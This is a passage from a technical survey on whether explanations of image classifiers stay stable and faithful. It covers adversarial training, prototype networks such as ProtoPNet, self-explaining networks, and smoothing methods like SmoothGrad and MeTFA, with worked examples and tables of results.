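The constraint alone reduced accuracy only slightly and gave little protection against attacks. This makes sense because, for a small change, the constraint only limits the gradient in the direction of that change. Colour adjustments cover a few of the many directions in which an image can change, and the gradient can still vary in the others. Attacked copies cover directions to which the network is especially sensitive, but using them reduced accuracy far more.

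Wu and colleagues offer only example pictures of their networks' explanations. In one, the plain network's Grad-CAM heatmap highlights the sky above some snow, while the constrained network's highlights the snowmobiles and people. The second heatmap looks more sensible, but they did not measure whether the constrained network's heatmaps were more correct or changed less between similar images.

### What adversarial training did to explanations in 2026

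In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a blurring step inside the network. They measured explanations for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

Adversarial training concentrated the heatmaps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when noise was added to the image. But it made them worse by one of the measures Agarwal and colleagues proposed, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the logits. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and, for gradient heatmaps, this instability score (lower is better).

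| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The blurring that Bhusal and colleagues present as a remedy improves on adversarial training without it, but ordinary training still has the best instability score on every dataset. The same is true for integrated gradients.

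It is less clear that adversarial training makes explanations more erratic. The instability score divides the change in the explanation by the change in the logits, and adversarial training should shrink the change in the logits because it is meant to keep the output steady. If the explanation's change falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the logits' change falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score rises from 2 to 3 although the explanation has become steadier. Reporting the two changes separately would show whether the explanations themselves become more erratic.

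Accuracy need not fall so far. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) train with larger steps, which tends to produce flatter networks. On ImageNette, this made gradient explanations harder to manipulate, with competitive accuracy and almost no extra computation. Penalising curvature directly gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long.

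The benefit often does not extend to explanations based on attention, the weights a transformer network uses to combine parts of its input. These weights normally have to add up to 1, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that larger training steps can let an attack change them more. When they removed this constraint, the benefit returned. A classifier can therefore become smoother without all of its explanations becoming steadier.

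### Are robust classifiers better explained?

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, tested whether heatmaps are more faithful when the classifier is robust. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18, the same network trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions. They tested six explainers on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images.

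Nielsen and colleagues first tried two common tests of correctness on CIFAR-10. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether accuracy falls quickly. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image and checks whether accuracy rises quickly. The results contradicted each other. Grad-CAM was the only explainer that did worse than random in the deletion test, and the only one that did better than random in the insertion test. They blame the blanked-out pixels, which the networks never saw in training.

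The paper's own test, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the heatmap to the image without removing anything. It repeats this several times and measures how far the accuracy falls. A steeper fall means the heatmap counts as more faithful. On this test, robust networks showed no consistent sign of being better explained, even though they tend to produce more plausible-looking heatmaps. The one exception was the Bayesian network, which did best with the plain gradient.

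The test favours the plain gradient almost by definition, because moving along the gradient is the fastest way to change the output. It can also make the heatmaps of robust networks look less faithful, because those networks are designed to lose little accuracy under small changes. Nielsen and colleagues correct for this by comparing each fall in accuracy with the fall under random noise, but they had trained one of the networks on such noise, so its comparison is too favourable. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the study doesn't settle the question for the classifiers in Wu's or Bhusal's experiments.

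Bhusal and colleagues claim only that their method doesn't sacrifice faithfulness, as measured by another pixel-removal test. Participants in their 65-person study rated its heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but those ratings can't show whether the heatmaps are correct. The evidence that smoother classifiers get steadier and more sensible-looking heatmaps is therefore much better than the evidence that the heatmaps are more correct.

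Training a classifier to be smoother also doesn't ensure that it uses the right features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable heatmap can still point to a misleading region. A classifier could resist every small attack and still rely on the snow behind the huskies, because a slight change to the pixels won't remove the snow. A heatmap that highlights the snow could then be stable and also correct about what the classifier uses.

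## Classifiers that contain their own explanation

An explainer such as LIME can misdescribe a classifier because it works separately, after the classifier has produced its output. In some classifiers, the explanation is instead a step in the calculation. The network computes a few quantities that a person can inspect, then combines them to get the output. The explanation is correct in one sense, because the output is computed from it, but smoothing it would change how the classifier decides.

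### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, a network that identifies 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples called prototypes. Each species has ten. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512) that represents one patch of the picture.
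2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity score, ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. For each species, it adds up the scores of all the prototypes, multiplied by learned weights, and converts the totals into probabilities.

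During training, each prototype moves onto the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species. The network can then display that patch beside the matching patch of the new photograph to show that "this looks like that". In one example, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

The score is most sensitive to changes in squared distance when the match is closest. If we ignore ε, the two scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.020 and 0.308. Adding 0.01 to each squared distance would lower the first score by 0.40 and the second by only 0.02.

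Step 3 can also make the displayed patch jump, for the same reason that the gradient of the max classifier flips. Suppose a prototype scores 3.95 on the bird's head and 3.90 on its stomach. If a slight change to the photograph shifts these scores to 3.91 and 3.92, the highest score falls by only 0.03, but the displayed patch moves from the head to the stomach. Both patches correctly show where the highest score came from.

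### What the design guarantees

In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), Nauta and Seifert apply the twelve properties to networks of this kind. They consider the correctness of the reasoning "fulfilled by design", because the explanation uses the same scores that produced the output. They exclude the image patches from this judgment, because turning a list of numbers back into a patch is a separate step that can go wrong.

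The original method enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and marks the area with the highest values. In tests that Nauta and Seifert review, a newer method located the important pixels more precisely. When experimenters deleted the pixels the newer method highlighted, the score fell faster than with the original method.

Even a perfectly located patch doesn't show why the two patches matched. The score could depend on colour, shape, texture or something a person can't see. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an extreme case, a manipulated network that classifies birds with 85% accuracy using prototypes taken from pictures of cars. The similarity scores do determine the predicted species, but "this wing looks like that car" doesn't help a person understand the prediction.

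Nauta and Seifert test continuity by comparing explanations only where the classification stays the same. Like attributions with the sum-to-output property, the scores have to change when the output for a species does. But they can also change while their weighted sum stays constant, if a rise in one prototype's score offsets a fall in another's. The locations don't enter the sum, so they can move without affecting the output as long as the highest scores stay the same.

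### Noise that moves the match

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a human. They tested each direction of this condition on photographs of birds.

To find patches that only the network treats as similar, they added faint noise to correctly classified photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise to raise a prototype's score at a new location and lower it at the old one. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head. The network still classified the noisy photographs correctly.

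They then repeated the attack on 200 photographs per network, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. The attack succeeded if at least one of the five scored higher at the new location. The table also shows the results for networks with adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
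| | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The success rates don't show how far the matches moved, because a move to any other patch counted. It also counted as a success when only one of five prototypes moved. Even so, the roughly 20-point drop in accuracy shows how much this remedy changed the classifier.

### Compression as a hidden clue

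Hoffmann and colleagues also looked for the reverse case, patches that only a person would find similar. They picked half of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed the training photographs of those species as JPEG files, which leaves barely visible traces. After training, they compared compressed and original versions of the same test photographs.

When they removed the compression, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply in their examples, and a different prototype often scored highest. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 80.19% on a test set compressed in the same way as the training set, but only 44.75% on the original photographs. The accuracy of the other two networks fell from 82.14% to 46.12% and from 81.08% to 49.60%.

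These averages understate the effect, because half of the species had the same photographs in both tests. If the two halves have equal numbers of photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by about 71 percentage points. The network had evidently learned to recognise those species by the compression traces.

The change in the scores was therefore correct. The scores could have stayed steady only if the network had not relied on compression. The display was misleading because it showed two similar-looking birds' heads and gave no sign that compression mattered. A person would reasonably conclude that the network had recognised the head.

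Hoffmann and colleagues then compressed a random half of the images during training, regardless of species. The scores became much less erratic, though the problem didn't disappear. Hoffmann and colleagues say their countermeasures reduce accuracy, and Nauta and Seifert repeat this, but any loss here was small. On original photographs, ResNet-18 reached 76.32%, up from 75.75% after ordinary training. ResNet-34 lost about two percentage points, and VGG-19, the third network, lost only 0.09. Removing a misleading clue can make an explanation steadier without making the classifier much worse.

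Averaging the scores over several noisy copies of a photograph would not be an equivalent repair. The network would become a different classifier if it used the averages to choose the species, and if it only displayed them, they would no longer be the scores behind its decision.

### Self-explaining networks and their penalty

ProtoPNet's final weights are the same for every photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the weights depend on the input:

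f(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + θ2(x)·h2(x) + …

Each h is a concept, such as the presence of a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, and each θ is the coefficient that gives that concept's influence on the output. The concepts can be raw input features, or the network can learn them. The explanation consists of the concepts and their coefficients.

Without a further constraint, the coefficients could change completely from one input to the next, and the formula would be no easier to interpret than any other neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

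λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J contains the rates at which the concepts change with the input, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the coefficients were constant, the two terms would be equal. By the product rule, their difference is h1·∇θ1 + h2·∇θ2 + …, so the penalty measures the combined effect of the changing coefficients on the output.

A small penalty doesn't guarantee steady coefficients. In the spectacles example, we can use the features frame and brow as the concepts and write the max classifier's output by giving the larger feature a coefficient of 1 and the smaller one 0. The penalty is then zero at t = 0.59 and t = 0.61, although the coefficients flip between them. If we instead give both features the same coefficient, equal to the output divided by their sum, that coefficient is about 0.504 at both points, but the penalty is about 0.71.

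The penalty is lower for the flipping coefficients because they match the gradient. A neural network's coefficients normally can't jump, but they can change very fast in a narrow region. If few training images fall in that region, the change will hardly affect the penalty.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measure stability separately. For each input, they search nearby inputs for the largest value of

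‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

On the max classifier, the flipping coefficients give a ratio of about 71 between t = 0.59 and t = 0.61, so this measure detects what the penalty misses.

On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest penalty tested. Their graphs for breast-cancer data and for COMPAS, a set of risk scores for reoffending, show a trade-off between stability and accuracy as the penalty varies. The penalty also often raised accuracy, which they attribute to regularisation, since it discourages overfitting. A stability penalty therefore needn't lower accuracy much, at least on small tasks like these.

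Their networks' explanations were also far more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and the other explainers they tested. Part of this advantage may come from comparing coefficients with contributions, since a linear model's coefficients stay constant while its Shapley values, which are equally correct, change with the input.

### Steady coefficients on unsteady concepts

The stability measure covers only the coefficients, but the explanation also includes the concepts. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the concepts.

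They altered a handwritten 9 so that its concept values became close to those of a 2. The network still labelled it 9, and the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered digit's concept values were typically closer to those of some digit from another class than an unaltered digit's were to those of its nearest neighbour in the same class. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, presumably on a scale of 0 to 1, about ten times the limit in Hoffmann's experiment.

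The second target was PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares whole images with prototypes. Its coefficients are constant, so it gets a perfect stability score by definition. An unaltered image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. After the attack, the network still output 2, but the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the two prototypes of a 2 were at 1.29 and 1.12.

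These distances were correct, since the network used them, but the explanation amounted to "this looks like a 0, so it is a 2". The stability measure can even give such a failure a better score, because it divides by the change in the concepts, so a larger change makes the ratio smaller. Zheng and colleagues suggest limiting how fast the concepts can change with the input, or including their attacks in training.

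### Do newer models match human similarity?

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype networks and concluded that the gap between computed and human similarity "remains unresolved". In one example, a network gives similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person.

Newer networks have made more progress on steadiness. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) leave a pretrained network unchanged and match its patches to a fixed list of learned codes. They tested it on a benchmark that alters an image's background and records the effect on the prototypes. Lower values are better throughout the table.

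| Model | Change in activation | Change in location | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.70 | 24.00 | 8.20 |
| ProtoViT | 2.92 | 21.68 | 2.60 |
| InfoDisent | 0.11 | 0.37 | 16.45 |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.80 | 11.72 | 1.73 |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.35 |

The transformer version of ProtoQuant has almost constant activations, but its matches still move nearly as much as ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of displaying the location. By contrast, InfoDisent's activations and locations barely change while its accuracy falls by more than 16 points, so an explanation can evidently look steady on this benchmark even when the classifier's decisions are unstable.

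The ProtoPNet figures may be unreliable, because five of the six values for ProtoPNet in the original table are identical to those for another network, ProtoTree. ProtoQuant's low activation change may be partly due to its scoring formula, which pushes scores toward 0 or 1, where small changes in the image have little effect.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its prototypes are steady either. *OPAL* (2026) checks whether a prototype keeps matching the same labelled part of a bird across photographs and under random noise. Removing two of the model's mechanisms left its accuracy intact but made the matches markedly less consistent and less stable.

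Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, address resemblance more directly. Their network retrieves whole training images as prototypes, which were on average 17.06% closer to the input than those of ProtoPFormer, an earlier model. But they measured closeness with LPIPS and DISTS, two metrics that approximate human judgments of similarity, so the result doesn't establish that people would see the prototypes as closer. Settings that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 97.37% also moderately reduced the quality of the explanations.

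A single distance may not capture how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites older evidence that these judgements depend on context and are asymmetric, so a person may find A more like B than B like A. The distance in ProtoPNet is the same in both directions and in every context. Later psychological work matched human judgements well by weighting the dimensions differently in each context, which suggests a possible fix.

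Concept bottleneck models avoid part of the problem by predicting concepts with human names, such as "red beak", and then deriving the class from them. But according to *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), such models generally lack a way to check whether a learned concept matches what people understand by its name. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), a concept bottleneck model's predictions were less robust to perturbation than a standard classifier's, even though its concepts stayed comparatively stable.

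Elhadri and colleagues recommend testing what a match depends on by changing one property of the image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. This would be more faithful than asking a language model to describe the two patches, because the description might be unrelated to the score. They also discuss systems in which people flag prototypes that make no sense and the network learns to avoid them. This can lower accuracy when useful features are unintuitive, because removing a prototype also removes its evidence.

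## Smoothing the explanation of an unstable classifier: what is gained and lost

An explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly continuous but carries no information about the classifier. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) therefore object to making explanations steadier for its own sake. They look for a way to make explanations both steadier and more correct.

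When nobody can change the classifier, the usual method is smoothing, which averages the explanations of many inputs close to the original. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients for many copies of an image, each with different random noise added.

### Averaging across a switch

The max classifier's confidence is the larger of the frame and brow values. Its gradient is (0, 1) at t = 0.59 and (1, 0) at t = 0.61. Suppose we average the gradient as the frame value varies uniformly by up to 0.05 either way, with the brow value fixed at 0.6. At t = 0.59, the frame value runs from 0.54 to 0.64. It exceeds 0.6 in 40% of that range, so 40% of the gradients are (1, 0), the rest are (0, 1), and the average is (0.4, 0.6). At t = 0.61, 60% of the gradients are (1, 0), and the average is (0.6, 0.4).

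The straight-line distance between the two explanations falls from about 1.41 to about 0.28. The jump disappears because the frame's score now rises evenly from 0 at t = 0.55 to 1 at t = 0.65.

But at t = 0.59 the frame has a score of 0.4, although increasing the frame slightly would not change the confidence. The average is correct for the neighbourhood, where a slight increase would raise the confidence at 40% of inputs, but wrong for the input itself. This error is unavoidable under the theory of Potyka and colleagues, in which only the gradient correctly predicts the effect of very small changes.

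Smoothing also makes the explanation change at inputs where it used to be steady. Between t = 0.56 and t = 0.58, the plain gradient stays at (0, 1), while the smoothed one goes from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.7). The frame's score still rises from 0 to 1 along the path, but over a longer stretch. In a series of 21 images, with the frame growing by 0.05 each time, the rise takes two steps, so a person would still see an abrupt change.

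For the max classifier, the smoothed gradient is the gradient of a different classifier, whose confidence is the original classifier's confidence averaged over the same range. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) bases its account of smoothing on this kind of averaging, called mollification, and uses it to design five ways of weighting nearby inputs.

The equivalence fails when the output jumps. The threshold classifier outputs 0 until the frame reaches 0.6 and 1 from then on, so its gradient is zero on both sides and SmoothGrad gives the frame a score of zero. Yet the averaged output rises from 0.4 at t = 0.59 to 0.6 at t = 0.61, a slope of 10. Smoothed Shapley values do reflect the jump, but they give the frame 0.4 at t = 0.59, where the output is 0, so they no longer sum to the output.

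### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues measure instability by *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖,

where Φ(x) is the explanation at x. On the max classifier at t = 0.59, if only the frame may change and r is 0.02, this is 1.41 for the plain gradient and 0.28 for the smoothed one.

*Infidelity* measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output. Let I be a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. The infidelity is the average over I of

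(I·Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The term I·Φ(x) is the change in output that the scores predict, and the square brackets hold the actual change.

The choice of distribution can determine which explanation has the lowest infidelity. The table shows the infidelity at t = 0.59, multiplied by 10,000, when the frame changes by a uniformly random amount.

| Size of the change to the frame | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient |
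|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 either way | 0 | 0.05 |
| Up to 0.05 either way | 2.13 | 1.12 |

The plain gradient predicts the effect of the smaller changes perfectly, because they leave the confidence at 0.6. Some of the larger changes push the frame past the brow and raise the confidence. The plain gradient misses this rise, while the smoothed gradient predicts part of it. Smoothing has therefore made the explanation's predictions worse for small changes but better for larger ones.

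Yeh and colleagues intend infidelity for large changes, such as blanking out square patches of an image. They also prove that several familiar attributions minimise infidelity for some choice of the perturbation I. The gradient minimises it for vanishingly small changes to single features, and Shapley values, once divided by the input, minimise it for a particular way of switching features off. Infidelity therefore doesn't settle which attribution is correct, but to use it, the tester has to state which changes' effects the explanation should predict.

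### When smoothing improves both

Two theorems describe what smoothing can achieve. The first is that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the explanations that went into it. Smoothing can still increase max-sensitivity at some inputs. At t = 0.56, with r = 0.02, it rises from 0 to 0.28.

The second theorem bounds the infidelity of the smoothed explanation by

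C2/(1 − 2√C1) × the average infidelity of the nearby explanations.

C1 is small when the classifier's response to a change varies little across the neighbourhood, relative to the nearby explanations' error in predicting that response at x. C2 is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of the nearby explanations have opposite signs and cancel. These errors partly cancel on the max classifier, where the explanation (0, 1) predicts no effect from a larger frame and (1, 0) predicts too large an effect.

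The smoothed explanation is sure to do at least as well as the nearby explanations on average if C2 is no larger than 1 − 2√C1. If C1 is 0.04, for example, C2 may be at most 0.6. The paper gives the condition as C1 ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but this must be a mistake, because the bound on infidelity is negative for any C1 above 0.25, and infidelity can't be negative.

The theorem compares the smoothed explanation with explanations at neighbouring points rather than with the original explanation at x. Yeh and colleagues consider the two comparisons very close in most cases. They can differ near a switch, as in the first row of the table above, where the plain gradient already had an infidelity of zero.

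In the experiments, smoothing varied each pixel by up to 0.2. The table shows results for the gradient and integrated gradients, both multiplied by the image. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Explainer | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gradient | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
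| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity for every explainer and dataset. This slightly overstates the result, because the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 didn't change to two decimal places. On ImageNet, smoothing halved the sensitivity and hardly affected infidelity. Even so, the figures show that a steadier explanation isn't always less correct.

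A different ImageNet result does show a conflict. An explanation optimised for low infidelity had an infidelity of 0.04, far below the others, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33.

The width of the neighbourhood matters too. When Yeh and colleagues widened it from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood can give a wrong score, as it does for the max classifier. If the frame value varies by 0.4 either way, the frame gets a score of 0.25 at t = 0.4, although its value would have to grow by half to have any effect. With a variation of 0.05, the frame gets the correct score of zero.

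A wide average works much better on a function whose gradient switches often. Yeh and colleagues construct one whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) each time the difference between the two features changes by 1. At the input (20, 11.9), the gradient for the second feature is zero, but raising that feature to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The smoothed gradient is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise. A user loses little when averaging hides hundreds of small switches, but the max classifier has only one switch, and its position may be what the user most needs to know.

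In a small experiment from the same paper, explanations with lower infidelity generally helped people more, but smoothing made almost no difference. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier used only the animal and another only the caption, and 16 people guessed from the heatmaps which half each classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation optimised for this task, which had an infidelity of zero. Smoothing reduced the infidelity of plain gradients from 0.55 to 0.38, but people were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed ones, which is no better than guessing. With 32 answers per explanation method, the difference is one correct answer.

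Protection against manipulation is a clearer gain. Dombrowski and colleagues made heatmaps match targets they had chosen, then largely recovered the original heatmaps by replacing ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation. SmoothGrad gave comparable protection but typically needed 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input per heatmap, while the softplus method needed only one forward and backward pass. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed heatmap directly, but heatmaps smoothed by either method were substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones.

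The softplus setting that worked well was a β of around 1. At that value, the max classifier's two scores stay almost equal on both sides of the switch. The explanation therefore hardly depends on the input, which is the only reason an attacker would struggle to change it.

### When a steadier explanation is less correct

Tan and Tian's *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023) reaches a less favourable conclusion. They prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. Robustness here must require more than a steady output, since the max classifier has one and its gradient still flips. For other models, combining the model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but these may be less faithful. They also prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, and support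 their theory with tests of six explainers on four network architectures.

The two papers are compatible, because one claims that smoothing can improve both properties and the other claims that it can improve one property while worsening the second. They also seem to measure correctness differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure amounts to the distance from the gradient if the noise is Gaussian and the distance Euclidean. By that measure the plain gradient is perfectly correct, and smoothing can only make it less so.

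Tadesse and colleagues drop the averaging and let the user set the balance directly. For a given set of inputs, they search for the scores w that minimise

λF · Σ ‖wn − ∇f(xn)‖² + λR · Σ ‖wn − wm‖² · Snm.

The first sum penalises scores that differ from the gradient. The second runs over all ordered pairs of inputs and penalises differences between their explanations, weighted by the similarity S of the inputs. The user chooses λF and λR and can add penalties for complicated explanations or for uneven scores among similar features.

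On the max classifier at t = 0.59 and t = 0.61, with both weights and the similarity set to 1, the scores with the lowest total penalty are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). These happen to equal the smoothed gradients from before. Their total penalty is 0.80, with 0.64 for incorrectness and 0.16 for instability. The plain gradients have a penalty of 4, all for instability, and scores of (0.5, 0.5) at both points have a penalty of 1, all for incorrectness.

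Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on mathematical functions and found that adding more noise could make explanations less faithful without making them any smoother. One such function is a sum of cubes. The slope of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over Gaussian noise of variance σ² gives 3x² + 3σ². Every score is too high by 3σ², so the differences between explanations don't change.

For a sum of exponentials, smoothing made both faithfulness and continuity worse. The slope of eˣ is eˣ, and averaging multiplies it by e^(σ²/2), or about 1.65 when σ is 1. The scores move away from the gradient, and the differences between them grow by the same factor. A test that rescales every heatmap to the same total would miss both effects.

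The best balance also depends on how the explanation will be used. Tadesse and colleagues cite evidence that people audit a model better with faithful explanations and answer "what if" questions better with robust ones. This fits the max example. An auditor asks what determined a particular decision, whereas a "what if" question concerns inputs some distance away, where the average can be a better guide.

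### Replacing the mean with the median

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variant called MeTFA, which makes noisy copies of an image, ten by default, and explains each one. For each pixel, it computes a confidence interval for the median score and averages only the scores inside that interval. A few extreme scores therefore affect the result less than they would affect an ordinary mean.

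The difference matters at a switch. On the max classifier at t = 0.59, the frame scores 0 in 60% of the noisy copies, so its median score is 0. With enough copies, MeTFA returns (0, 1) at t = 0.59 and (1, 0) at t = 0.61, which restores both the jump and the correct description of each input. With ten copies split six to four, MeTFA still gives the frame a score of about 0.29.

In tests on image classifiers, MeTFA made the scores much steadier. For RISE heatmaps, it reduced the average standard deviation under noise from 0.116 to 0.050. It was also 5 to 11% steadier than SmoothGrad on noisy images.

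Gan and colleagues measured faithfulness by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher values are better. They tested each heatmap on the original image and on noisy copies. ScoreCAM, like Grad-CAM, combines a network's feature maps. IGOS searches for a small region that accounts for the output.

| Explainer | Original image, without MeTFA | Original image, with MeTFA | Noisy copies, without MeTFA | Noisy copies, with MeTFA |
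|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

MeTFA made ScoreCAM and RISE slightly less faithful on the original images, and a third explainer more faithful. All three became more faithful on the noisy copies. The results for ScoreCAM and RISE resemble the max example, where smoothing makes the explanation worse for the input itself but better for its neighbourhood.

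Gan and colleagues suggest that the original heatmaps overfit non-robust patterns. But as Ilyas and colleagues argued, hiding such patterns makes an explanation less correct if the classifier uses them.

The large gains on noisy copies should also be interpreted cautiously. The insertion score is the confidence for the partly revealed image divided by the confidence for the whole image, and with MeTFA it averaged about 1.29 for ScoreCAM and RISE. Revealing part of a noisy image therefore often gave a higher confidence than showing all of it. Images whose confidence fell sharply under noise may dominate the average.

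Results were better for text. Gan and colleagues explained a classifier of toxic comments with LEMNA, an explainer that draws random samples, and used synonyms as noise. MeTFA halved the standard deviation of the scores, from 0.180 to 0.089, and improved all three measures of faithfulness. Part of this improvement may come from averaging away LEMNA's own sampling noise. Removing that noise doesn't make the explanation less correct, because it comes from LEMNA rather than the classifier.

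### Moving the smoothing into the network

*On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) attributes grainy gradient heatmaps to the network's reliance on fine detail. SmoothGrad removes that detail by explaining what is in effect a smoother surrogate for the classifier that made the decision. The paper measures the resulting gap in faithfulness and proposes training the network itself with a smoothed version of ReLU. The 2026 studies by Bhusal, Mehrpanah and their colleagues also change the training. Changing the training avoids explaining a surrogate, but it does not help someone who must explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made.

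### What a smoothed explanation should state

People tend to assume that an explanation also applies to similar-looking inputs. When it doesn't, they may act wrongly, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. A smoothed explanation should therefore come with a description of the neighbourhood it averages over. This description needs some care for photographs, because "each pixel varied by up to 0.2" describes grainy copies of one face, whereas the next image on a semantic path shows a clean face with slightly more frame.

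The explanation should also report any switch inside the neighbourhood, because the average can't show it. The linear model 0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2 has the gradient (0.4, 0.6) everywhere, which is also the smoothed explanation of the max classifier at t = 0.59. Only the individual gradients behind the average differ, since they are all the same for the linear model but a mix of (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the max classifier. SmoothGrad already computes these gradients, so it could group them and show one heatmap per group.

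MeTFA's confidence interval is only a partial substitute. With ten copies split six to four, the interval for the frame's score runs from 0 to 1, which at least shows that something changes. With a thousand copies it would shrink to 0, because it measures uncertainty about the median rather than the spread of the scores.

A full statement for the face at t = 0.59 would be short: the frame's score averages 0.4 over frame values from 0.54 to 0.64, but it is 0 below 0.60, where this face lies, and 1 above.

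## When a continuity test fails, is the explainer or the classifier at fault?

Whether an unsteady explanation should be smoothed depends on why it is unsteady. The explainer may have reacted to a difference between the inputs that didn't affect the classifier. The classifier may have behaved differently on the two inputs. Or the tester may have compared inputs that weren't alike. Researchers disagree about how to tell these causes apart, and about how useful an explanation is when it correctly reflects an erratic classifier.

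### A search for the worst neighbour

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the first formal measure of stability for explanations of single inputs came from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, they compute for each input x

L(x) = max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

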